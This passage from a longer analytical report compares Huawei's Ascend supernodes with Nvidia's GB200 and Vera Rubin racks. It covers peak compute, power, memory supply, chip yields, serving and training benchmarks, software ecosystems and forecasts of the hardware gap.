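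Meta's figures show the same effect without the formula. Its 32,000-GPU job was productive 95 to 97% of the time, equivalent to about 31,000 GPUs running without interruption. With 98,000 GPUs productive 44% of the time, the equivalent is 43,000, so three times the hardware would do only 1.4 times the work. Restarting one copy at a time raises the gain from 1.4 to about 2.5 times.

Failures are therefore a bigger problem for a company that makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. If it uses three chips in place of one, and each is as reliable as the chip it replaces, it has to recover from each failure three times as fast to spend the same share of time on useful work.

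## Comparing an Nvidia system with a Huawei system

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has higher peak computing performance than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, although each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip. It makes up the difference by using five times as many chips, but it fills 16 racks instead of one and draws nearly four times the power. An accurate comparison can therefore favor either system, depending on the measure used.

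### How to compare fairly

A fair comparison of two machines' hardware takes five steps:

1. Use the same number format for both. An FP4 figure for one machine and a BF16 figure for the other can differ by a factor of four even if the chips are equally good.
2. Leave out sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four weights are zero, and Nvidia often quotes the doubled peak. This gives the GB200 NVL72 360 PFLOPS in BF16, but ordinary models get at most the dense peak of 180.
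3. Count packages, not dies. Nvidia first announced its Vera Rubin rack as the NVL144, because its 72 GPUs have two dies each. In his 2025 keynote, Xu said the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 had 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144. Counting packages on both sides, it has 114 times as many.
4. Separate machines that customers already have from those a company has only announced, and use the size actually on offer.
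5. Divide the peak by the number of chips, racks and watts, and by the price if it is known. The power figures have to cover the same parts, because a figure for the chips alone leaves out CPUs, switches and optical modules.

These steps compare peak figures. Delivered throughput also depends on utilisation, which depends on software, so comparing it requires running the same model on both systems.

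### GB200 NVL72 and CloudMatrix384

Customers already use both of these machines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists SemiAnalysis's estimates of their totals, from which the other rows follow:

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | |
| Power of the whole system | 145 kW | 559 kW | |
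| Dense BF16 peak | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | Huawei, 1.7 times |
| Peak per accelerator | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 3.2 times |
| Peak per rack | 180 PFLOPS | 19 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 9.6 times |
| Peak per kilowatt | 1.24 PFLOPS | 0.54 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 2.3 times |
| HBM capacity | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | Huawei, 3.6 times |
| HBM capacity per kilowatt | 95 GB | 88 GB | Nvidia, 1.1 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | Huawei, 2.1 times |
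| HBM bandwidth per kilowatt | 4.0 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | Nvidia, 1.8 times |

Huawei leads in every total and Nvidia in every ratio. The 2.3-fold gap in operations per watt comes from dividing each machine's power by its peak:

- GB200 NVL72: 145 ÷ 180 = 0.81 kilowatts per PFLOPS
- CloudMatrix384: 559 ÷ 300 = 1.86 kilowatts per PFLOPS

Each 910C uses 1.46 kilowatts and each Nvidia GPU uses 2.01, including its share of the switches, CPUs and other parts. Huawei's chip therefore uses 72% as much power as Nvidia's to provide 31% as much peak computing performance. Matching CloudMatrix384's total peak performance would take 120 of Nvidia's GPUs, which would draw about 240 kilowatts.

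These power figures are estimates. In their original analysis, Patel and colleagues wrote that CloudMatrix384 needs 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's rack and 2.5 times the power per operation. Those ratios would be consistent with Nvidia's rack drawing about 136 kilowatts instead of 145.

The number format can change the ranking too. The efficiency figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* imply that a 910C has a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8). That gives Huawei's machine about 580 quadrillion operations a second, 1.6 times the 360 PFLOPS that Nvidia's rack reaches in FP8. But Nvidia's rack also supports FP4, which the 910C does not, and has a dense peak of 720 PFLOPS in that format. If each machine uses its fastest format, Nvidia leads by 1.25 times in total and 4.8 times per kilowatt. That comparison breaks the first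 rule, but it matters to a customer whose model works well in FP4.

Prices are less certain. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a CloudMatrix384 cost about $8 million, compared with about $3 million for an NVL72. On those figures, the NVL72 provides about 1.6 times as much peak BF16 compute per dollar. Electricity adds relatively little to the cost. Tom's Hardware reports a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, running a CloudMatrix384 at full power for a year would cost about $270,000, or about 3% of its purchase price.

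Nvidia's rack is therefore the better choice for an operator with a fixed power connection or a small building. CloudMatrix384 makes more sense for a customer who has plenty of power and needs a lot of memory in one scale-up domain, or who cannot buy Nvidia's chips.

### Vera Rubin NVL72 and the Ascend 950 supernode

The next pair of machines looks quite different. Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin NVL72 at 1,260 PFLOPS in FP8. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gives 1,000 PFLOPS for the Atlas 950 with 1,024 NPUs. Huawei has not given the whole machine's power, so the table uses the accelerators alone, at 2,300 watts for each Rubin GPU and 950 for each Ascend module:

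| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Atlas 950 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 1,024 | |
| Compute racks | 1 | 16 | |
| Power of the accelerators | 166 kW | 973 kW | |
| Dense FP8 peak | 1,260 PFLOPS | 1,000 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 1.3 times |
| Peak per accelerator | 17.5 PFLOPS | 1.0 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 18 times |
| Peak per rack | 1,260 PFLOPS | 63 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 20 times |
| Peak per kilowatt | 7.6 PFLOPS | 1.0 PFLOPS | Nvidia, 7.4 times |
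| HBM capacity | 20.7 TB | 131–147 TB | Huawei, 6–7 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,580 TB/s | 1,640–4,100 TB/s | Huawei, 1.0–2.6 times |

The HBM ranges cover the two versions of Huawei's chip that Xu described in 2025. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes with 4 terabytes a second. Shan and colleagues explain that both use the same compute dies. The PR is a cheaper version for prompt processing and recommendation systems, while the DT is for text generation and training.

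Nvidia's system now leads even in total peak FP8 performance. Huawei's has 14 times as many chips, but each Rubin GPU is about 18 times as fast as a Huawei chip. In the previous generation, Huawei's system led in total peak 8-bit performance because it had 5.3 times as many chips and each Nvidia chip was only 3.3 times as fast.

Huawei's system is still ahead in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists 288 PFLOPS in BF16 for its rack. If the Ascend 950's 16-bit peak is half its FP8 peak, 1,024 of them reach about 500 PFLOPS, or 1.7 times as much. Most of the arithmetic throughput Nvidia added in Rubin is in shorter formats, so Nvidia's advantage depends on whether the model stays accurate in those formats.

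Nvidia advertises 3,600 PFLOPS of FP4 compute for running models and 2,520 for training them. The higher figure relies on a feature Nvidia calls adaptive compression, so the lower one is the better comparison with Huawei's 2,000.

The 256 terabytes of unified memory in Huawei's announcements is not comparable with Nvidia's 20.7 terabytes of HBM, because 1,024 NPUs have far less HBM than that. The rest could be CPU memory. But 256 terabytes is also exactly how much memory a 48-bit address can cover, so the figure may be the most the chips can address rather than the amount Huawei installs.

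News reports sometimes mix figures from two sizes of the machine. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes the version with 1,024 chips as several times faster than Nvidia's NVL144. In 2025, Xu claimed 6.7 times the NVL144's computing power, but for the version with 8,192 chips. The smaller version has an eighth of that power, or about 0.8 times that of Nvidia's rack.

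### Announced sizes and sizes on offer

Both of Huawei's next-generation supernodes have become smaller since Xu presented them in September 2025:

| | Announced in 2025 | Described in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 supernode | 8,192 NPUs, 8 EFLOPS in FP8 | 1,024 NPUs, 1 EFLOPS, on sale |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 15,488 NPUs, 30 EFLOPS in FP8 | 4,096 NPUs, 8 EFLOPS, due in 2027 |

Peak compute per NPU is almost the same in both columns, just under 1 PFLOPS for the 950 and just under 2 for the 960, so the reduction is in the number of chips. At a round table with journalists in September 2026, Xu said that the 960's specifications were the same as he had given a year earlier and that only the schedule had moved forward. His remarks come from *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), a summary that China Economic Net published in October. TechNode reports that Huawei now plans the 960DT chip for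 the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third.

It is unclear whether customers can still order a supernode with 8,192 NPUs. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives 8,192 as the maximum and 1,024 as the number in the demonstration machine. It also gives a peak of 2 EFLOPS in FP4, which is right for 1,024 NPUs, but 8,192 would have a peak of 16 EFLOPS. 董 and 白, however, give 1,024 as the maximum for the 950 generation.

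Huawei's public remarks do not explain either reduction. DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点*, on the September keynote, gives the figure of 4,096 NPUs without mentioning the earlier 15,488. At the September round table, a journalist asked about a figure of 256,000 chips from a Huawei paper. Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division, said that number suited models with 10 to 40 trillion weights and the power available to one data-centre site. His answer explains the size of a cluster of many supernodes, but not why one supernode has 1,024 chips.

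Huawei's engineers had earlier argued for larger supernodes. In a simulation based on records of real jobs, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* found that a 384-NPU supernode could keep over 94% of its NPUs assigned to jobs. With 224 NPUs, the share fell below 91%, because jobs that need a block of NPUs leave a larger share unassigned in a smaller supernode. The paper also calculated that the switch cost per NPU stays nearly constant as a supernode grows, as long as the design uses every switch port.

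A product on sale may also be hard to get. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service was due to open on 30 September in China and 30 November in global markets. But at the round table Xu said that Huawei had released the 950PR first, in modest numbers, and was still testing supernodes with the 950DT. He expected volume deliveries around the end of 2026 or early 2027. For large training runs, the Atlas 950 was therefore still only an announced machine in September, while Vera Rubin racks were already reaching customers.

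### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* contains an unusually detailed test of what a Huawei supernode delivers in practice. Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow wrote serving software called CloudMatrix-Infer and ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the machine's 384 NPUs. The software divides the work among three pools:

- Prefill uses 96 NPUs, in six groups of 16, to process prompts.
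- Decode uses the other 160 NPUs as a single group to generate answers. They have 320 dies, each of which holds one expert per layer. These are the model's 256 routed experts, 32 extra copies of routed experts to spread the load, and 32 copies of the shared expert.
- Caching uses the CPUs' memory to store results from earlier prompts, which any NPU can fetch over UnifiedBus.

The pooled cache lets the software send a request to any free prefill group, wherever the stored results are. When the cache already held half of each prompt, users waited 34% less time for the first token. Fetching the cache over UnifiedBus instead of the ordinary data-centre network raised prompt throughput by up to 1.5 times.

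Like DeepSeek's own software, CloudMatrix-Infer splits each batch in two to overlap computing with communication. This raised prompt throughput by 23 to 31%, but output throughput by only 6 to 9%. The paper cites a 35% gain from the same technique on H100s. UnifiedBus moves expert traffic faster than the H100s' network, so there is less waiting time for the overlap to save.

The 910C has no FP8 mode, so the engineers converted the model to INT8. The converted model scored close to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. For example, it scored 90.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while DeepSeek's service scored 91.1.

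The paper compares its results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. These are the throughputs in tokens a second per accelerator, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens for most tests:

| System | Prompts, as run | Prompts, balanced experts | Output | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix-Infer | 5,655 | 6,688 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 7,417 | 2,172 | 55.6 ms |
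| DeepSeek on H800, live service | 4,026 | – | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| DeepSeek on H800, test run | – | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50.2 ms |

The paper's abstract gives a projection of 6,688, which assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens. With the actual, uneven distribution, the system processed 5,655. In both cases, an H100 running SGLang, an open-source serving program, was about 11% faster.

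The paper's claim to beat Nvidia is based on throughput divided by each chip's peak 8-bit speed. CloudMatrix-Infer processed 3.76 prompt tokens a second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed, compared with 3.18 for the H100. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights, and so roughly 74 billion operations, per token, which puts utilisation at 28% for Huawei and 24% for Nvidia. For output tokens, utilisation was about 10% and 8%. These estimates leave out the attention operations over earlier tokens, but they show that Huawei's chips were used at least as fully as Nvidia's.

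Generating text often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so peak 8-bit speed is a questionable basis for comparing output. The 910C reads HBM at 3.2 terabytes a second, and the H100 and H800 at about 3.35. For each terabyte a second of memory bandwidth, CloudMatrix-Infer produced 607 output tokens, SGLang on the H100 648 and DeepSeek's test run 694. Nvidia's chips therefore led by 7 to 14% on this measure, whereas they trailed when output was divided by peak 8-bit speed.

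The comparison controls for the model, the approximate prompt length and, for output, the approximate speed per user. But the paper uses existing Nvidia results, so software versions and test methods differ. DeepSeek's live figures are averages over real traffic, whereas CloudMatrix-Infer processed uniform test prompts. The Nvidia chips also used FP8 and were in ordinary eight-chip servers, so the results combine the effects of the chip, the links and the software. The paper doesn't compare power or cost.

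The output result also depends on the team's assumption that 70% of guessed tokens would be right. The model produces one token and guesses another in each step, so a step yields 1.7 tokens on average and must take about 84 milliseconds to give 49.4 milliseconds per token. If only half the guesses were right, the time per token would rise to 56 milliseconds, over the 50-millisecond limit, and throughput would fall to about 1,700. SGLang's result uses the same assumption.

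Faster answers lower the machine's throughput considerably. To meet a limit of 30 milliseconds per token, CloudMatrix-Infer had to cut the batch from 96 requests per NPU to 24, and it produced 974 tokens a second per NPU. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the batch fell to eight requests per NPU and throughput to 538 tokens a second.

The test shows that a 910C in a supernode can come close to an H100 or H800 on a model that suits it. The H100 and H800 are a generation older than the GB200, so the result does not settle the comparison between the two supernodes. SemiAnalysis has run R1 on the GB200 rack, but with different prompt lengths and number formats, so its throughput figures are not directly comparable with those from this test.

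### DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950DT

Shan and colleagues analysed the newer 950DT in June 2026, using a record of three output steps from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model ran on 16 ranks (dies or chips) that shared the experts. The record shows when each operation starts and which operations overlap, which indicates how well Huawei's software organises the work. It does not show how many tokens per second the system produces for paying users.

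Each chip has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler element-by-element work. Huawei's software assigns the two kinds of core to different tasks so that the tasks don't compete for the same cores. For example, the chip runs the shared expert alongside the routed experts without slowing them down. A small general-purpose processor on the chip works out how to divide the attention calculation, which avoids a round trip to the server's CPU. The chip also has a dedicated communication engine, which can combine data from other chips without using the cores that run the model.

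Huawei had this working on the day DeepSeek released V4, and part of DeepSeek's official service has run on Huawei hardware since then. Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported V4 properly that day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's did.

They also praise how Huawei reports speed. Huawei publishes the time each output step takes, and customers can calculate their own speed from the number of guessed tokens their work accepts. This avoids assuming a fixed acceptance rate, such as the 70% used in the CloudMatrix-Infer test.

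SemiAnalysis said it had throughput figures for the 950DT and would compare the chip with Nvidia's H200 and B200 in the same benchmark. That test will be more informative than Huawei's claims. 云鹏 reports that Huawei promises two to three times the inference performance of other products, with delays under 10 milliseconds, but does not name those products or describe the test.

### Training on Ascend

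Training is a harder test than serving, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is the best-documented example on Ascend. It closely resembles DeepSeek-V3 and has the same number of experts. It has 718 billion weights and uses 39 billion of them per token. In its 2025 report on the model, Huawei gave a utilisation of 30% on about 6,000 NPUs, and it later said further work had raised this to 41%.

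Zhao and colleagues reported utilisation of 39 to 44% for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, depending on how they counted the attention operations. The two systems' similar figures are not directly comparable, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8 but calculated utilisation against the chip's BF16 peak, which is half as high. Measured against the FP8 peak, DeepSeek's utilisation would be about half as much. DeepSeek still got more training out of each chip, because the H800 could use the faster format and the older Ascend chips could not.

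Utilisation on Ascend also depends on the model. Pangu Ultra, a Huawei model with 135 billion weights and no experts, reached over 50% on 8,192 NPUs. That suggests the chips' arithmetic units work well and that expert traffic causes much of the loss in Pangu Ultra MoE. A supernode should reduce this loss, but neither model's utilisation figure was measured on one.

China Telecom also trained its TeleChat2 language models on Ascend hardware, and the Beijing company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. According to 凤凰网科技, the CloudMatrix384 generation is the only Chinese supernode used to train a state-of-the-art model, but the article's wording is promotional and it does not name the model.

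The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It then used Nvidia's chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The reported problems included unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with how few companies have trained large models on Ascend, though many serve models there.

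Huawei says the Ascend 950 solves these problems. 云鹏 reports claims of 1.5 to 1.7 times the training efficiency of unnamed alternatives, and of stable training for a month at a time on more than 10,000 chips. At the September round table, Xu said, without giving percentages, that tests had already verified a large rise in utilisation, and that leading model developers liked this most about the 950.

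Huawei's simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, which showed a 2.75-fold gain from supernodes, is hard to use as a substitute. 陈 reports that the simulation often put utilisation in a conventional cluster below 30%. A 2.75-fold gain from 30% would bring utilisation to 82%, far above the results for Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3. So either the simulated conventional cluster had utilisation far below 30%, or the supernode result is unrealistic.

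Xu expects developers to train many models on 950DT supernodes from 2027 and says supply, more than demand, will limit how many. If he is right, developers outside Huawei should soon be able to report utilisation from complete training runs.

### CUDA, CANN and the software gap

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. PyTorch passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. On Nvidia's chips, the kernels and the tools for writing them belong to CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has developed since the 2000s. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, includes the drivers, a runtime that assigns work and memory to the chip, libraries of ready-made kernels, and a compiler that merges operations to avoid unnecessary memory reads and writes.

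An adapter lets ordinary PyTorch programs run on Ascend with few changes. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes the move to Ascend as "almost friction-free", but the paper comes from Huawei, which sells the chips. A program that includes custom CUDA kernels needs new ones for Ascend, and researchers often write such kernels when they try a new kind of layer. Even when a standard kernel works, it may run slowly until an engineer adapts it to the chip's memory and cores.

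Huawei's best kernels are nearly as efficient as Nvidia's. In one test of DeepSeek's attention calculation, the 910C reached 65.4% of its peak arithmetic rate and the H800 reached 66.7%. When memory speed was the limit, the 910C reached 84.1% of its peak bandwidth and the H800 reached 89.6%. Huawei still has to provide kernels of this quality for everything a developer might want to run.

Software can change results more than a new generation of chips. Shan and colleagues measured DeepSeek V4 Pro on AMD's MI355X accelerator, which produced only one or two tokens a second per user on release day. AMD's engineers replaced slow fallback code with proper kernels and raised throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month. Even Nvidia's B200, which worked well from the start, went from about 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 in six weeks. A comparison between Nvidia and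 Huawei therefore needs software of the same date on both sides, and it can become outdated within weeks.

Liao acknowledged that CUDA had an overwhelming advantage two years ago, because researchers had grown up with it, but argued that CUDA matters less now. Newer models divide their work into many small operations, which run inefficiently if PyTorch launches them one by one, so leading laboratories write large combined kernels in new programming languages. Developers who have to write new kernels anyway lose less by choosing another chip.

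That argument is plausible for laboratories with strong engineering teams, and the quick support for V4 is evidence for it. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, and Huawei's engineers prepared the software for its release. A university group with an unusual model gets no such help and is more likely to need code that exists only for CUDA.

Huawei began opening CANN's source code in August 2025 so that outsiders could fill such gaps. CANN had 3,500 monthly active developers in July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, and 5,200 in September, according to 云鹏. Nvidia counts millions of CUDA developers, but that includes people who only use the platform. For now, Ascend is probably most competitive on popular Chinese models that Huawei tunes itself, and furthest behind on new research code.

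## How far more chips can make up for weaker ones

A company with weaker chips can match a rival's total computing power if it makes enough of them, but Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia as well as weaker ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Weighting each chip by its peak performance relative to an Nvidia H100, Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, about 26 times as much.

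Huawei could sell more chips than it makes. In late 2026 its output depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get.

### What a thousand supernodes add up to

In September 2026 Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, up from about 300 a year earlier. If each has 384 chips, 1,000 of them contain 384,000 chips with a combined BF16 peak of 300,000 PFLOPS. The equivalent in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, at 180 PFLOPS each, is

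300,000 ÷ 180 = 1,667 racks, or 120,000 GPUs

The Huawei machines would draw about 560 megawatts at full load and the Nvidia racks about 240.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes an average of about 1.5 million GPUs a quarter, so 120,000 GPUs are about a week's production. Most of the GPUs Nvidia makes in 2026 are faster than those in the GB200 rack, so Nvidia takes about five days to ship as much peak computing power as all 1,000 supernodes have.

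The number of 910C supernodes may be below 1,000, because 董 and 白 give that figure for supernodes of the whole Ascend series. Some may also have fewer than 384 chips. But supernodes hold only some of the chips Huawei has made. Epoch AI's figures imply about a million 910Cs by the end of 2026, and most of them must be in ordinary servers or not yet installed.

### Logic wafers and yield

Every accelerator starts as dies on a silicon wafer, and some dies have defects. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

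yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

so it drops quickly as dies get bigger. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. The same defect rate gives these results for the two accelerators, each of which needs two dies:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
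| Finished chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| 16-bit peak per wafer | 5.5 PFLOPS | 12.6 PFLOPS |

Real yields are probably higher, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. Still, the 950 in the table gets more than twice as much computing power out of each wafer as the 910C, which may be why Huawei replaced the 910C with it even though it is slower in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei also needs SMIC's wafers more than it used to, since many 910C dies came from TSMC, which made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US rules.

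Memory, rather than SMIC's tight capacity, seems to be limiting Huawei's accelerator production at the moment. At 25 chips per wafer, the roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 42,000 wafers. Huawei also sells more than 50 million phone chips a year, which would take about 156,000 wafers at the same defect rate. If it had enough memory, it could make many more accelerators by using some of those wafers for them.

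McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but only enough memory for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Epoch AI now puts the 2025 total at 800,000, so SemiAnalysis seems to have underestimated how much memory Huawei had in stock.

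### Memory, the limit in late 2026

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in late 2024, just before export controls took effect. Each held 16 gigabytes, so a 910C needs eight, and 1,000 supernodes contain about 3 million. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate for that year's production divides into four parts:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
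| 950PR | Slower memory that is not standard HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the chips avoid the shortage by using memory with half the bandwidth of the 910C's, which limits them mostly to processing prompts.

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei doesn't name the source of the HBM it ships. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, around the end of the year. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about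 70% at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. In one test, CXMT's chips also performed more like the older HBM3.

Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

Smuggling fills part of the gap in HBM supply, at a high price. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and told some that its next chip, the 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which are barred from selling it to China. Smugglers reportedly bond the memory to worthless processors, carry the packages across the border and melt the solder to recover the stacks, many of which crack or warp. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

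One of those dealers said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack and a 950DT needs four, the memory alone would cost about $16,000. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the chip's price by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The cost of memory would help explain that increase.

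The clearest evidence that memory is the limit comes from people familiar with CXMT's plans, who told Reuters that Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise output. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Huawei's older chip had sold out, so weak demand is not holding output back.

### Optics, electricity and money

Huawei's large machines need a lot of optical modules, but China can make them. A supernode with 6,912 modules uses 18 per accelerator, and 1,000 such machines need about 6.9 million. Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the world's largest suppliers. The signal-processing chips in ordinary modules come mainly from American companies, but Huawei's linear-drive modules don't need them. The Atlas 950 uses only about four modules per accelerator, so demand for modules should grow more slowly than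 the number of accelerators.

Electricity is an even weaker limit. The 1,000 supernodes draw about 317 megawatts more than the equivalent Nvidia racks. At the low Chinese price of $56 per megawatt-hour, running the supernodes at full load for a year costs an extra $155 million, or about 2% of their $8 billion purchase price.

Matching Nvidia's whole 2026 output with 910Cs would take about 29 million chips and 42 gigawatts. Running them all year would use less than 4% of the electricity China generates, which is a lot for one industry but possible. Cheap power could therefore make up for the 910C's inefficiency, but Huawei makes only about a nineteenth of the chips needed.

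Cost matters more. The equivalent Nvidia racks would cost about $5 billion, and Huawei's disadvantage has probably grown since that estimate. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000, which gave the B300 a 3.4-fold lead in FP4 performance per dollar and no lead in memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 has a 6.3-fold lead in FP4 performance per dollar and a 1.9-fold lead in bandwidth per dollar. Most Chinese buyers can't choose the B300, though, so the comparison is a better guide to Huawei's costs than to its sales.

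American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, and McGuire cites a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027. He attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of chips. That seems right, because Chinese companies bought all the chips Huawei had in stock and then accepted a price rise of up to 50%, which they would be unlikely to do if they were short of money.

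### The case that systems close much of the gap

Huawei and other Chinese companies that sell supernodes argue that the whole system now matters more than the single chip. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the same shift across the industry, citing supernodes from Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon at one Shanghai conference. Li Liu, a vice-president of Sugon, expects standard modules to make high-end computing easier to obtain.

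Some independent analysts accept parts of the argument. Patel and colleagues, for example, pointed to China's plentiful power. Epoch AI considers large systems and networking Huawei's most competitive area, because spreading a model's experts over many chips reduces the load on each weak chip.

Epoch AI also describes how Huawei's software could catch up. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and reported what failed. Chinese developers have few alternatives to Huawei's chips, so they could do the same for its software and design models that suit its hardware. DeepSeek has already done some of this with V4.

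DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C's performance in practice at 60% of an H100's, according to McGuire. In Huawei's own test on CloudMatrix384, the 910C processed prompts at 90% of an H100's speed and generated text at 89%. If better links and software explained the whole difference between 60% and 90%, they would have made each chip 1.5 times as useful. That would be a large gain for one generation of machines, but the tests differed in too many ways to prove that links and software caused it.

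In large clusters, failures and waiting times make it unlikely that effective computing power grows linearly with cluster size, although Huawei says its design allows this. Epoch AI expects that the 8,192-chip Atlas 950, unlike the smaller CloudMatrix384, cannot let all its chips send data at full speed at once. An extra layer of switches joins its eight blocks of 1,024 chips, and traffic between blocks may have to share slower routes. The version on sale has only one block, so it avoids the extra layer.

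Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He wanted permission to sell to China at the time, and Huawei's strength was his best argument for it.

### Forecasts of a lasting gap

Three forecasts reach the opposite conclusion, but they aren't fully independent, because two are from McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and supports the export controls. He wrote one and gave the other in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* (2025). The third is from Epoch AI.

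In the interview, McGuire assumed that Huawei can combine any number of chips without loss, which is more than the evidence on large clusters supports. He also assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips in 2027, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. With 30% of dies and 75% of packages usable, he calculated that this would take 11 million wafers. TSMC makes about 17 million a year for all its customers. A calculation using two dies the size of the Ascend 950's gives 12.4 million wafers, so his figure is about right if his assumptions are correct.

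In the middle case of McGuire's written forecast, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles both figures. He assumed Nvidia would make 6.75 million and 10.1 million in those years. Even in the high case, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Over the same period, Nvidia's best chip goes from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times.

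Epoch AI assumes that SMIC will stay at the 5 to 7 nm class until at least 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's leading process. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more silicon in each package, which raises the risk that a package will be faulty.

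For memory, the model uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 75% of this at first and 65% later. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the gap would divide as follows:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
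| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. As China makes more memory, the main limit on Huawei becomes how much computing each chip can do with its memory. Nvidia's lead falls from 71 times to 32 when measured by memory bandwidth instead, which is the more relevant measure for a company that mostly generates text.

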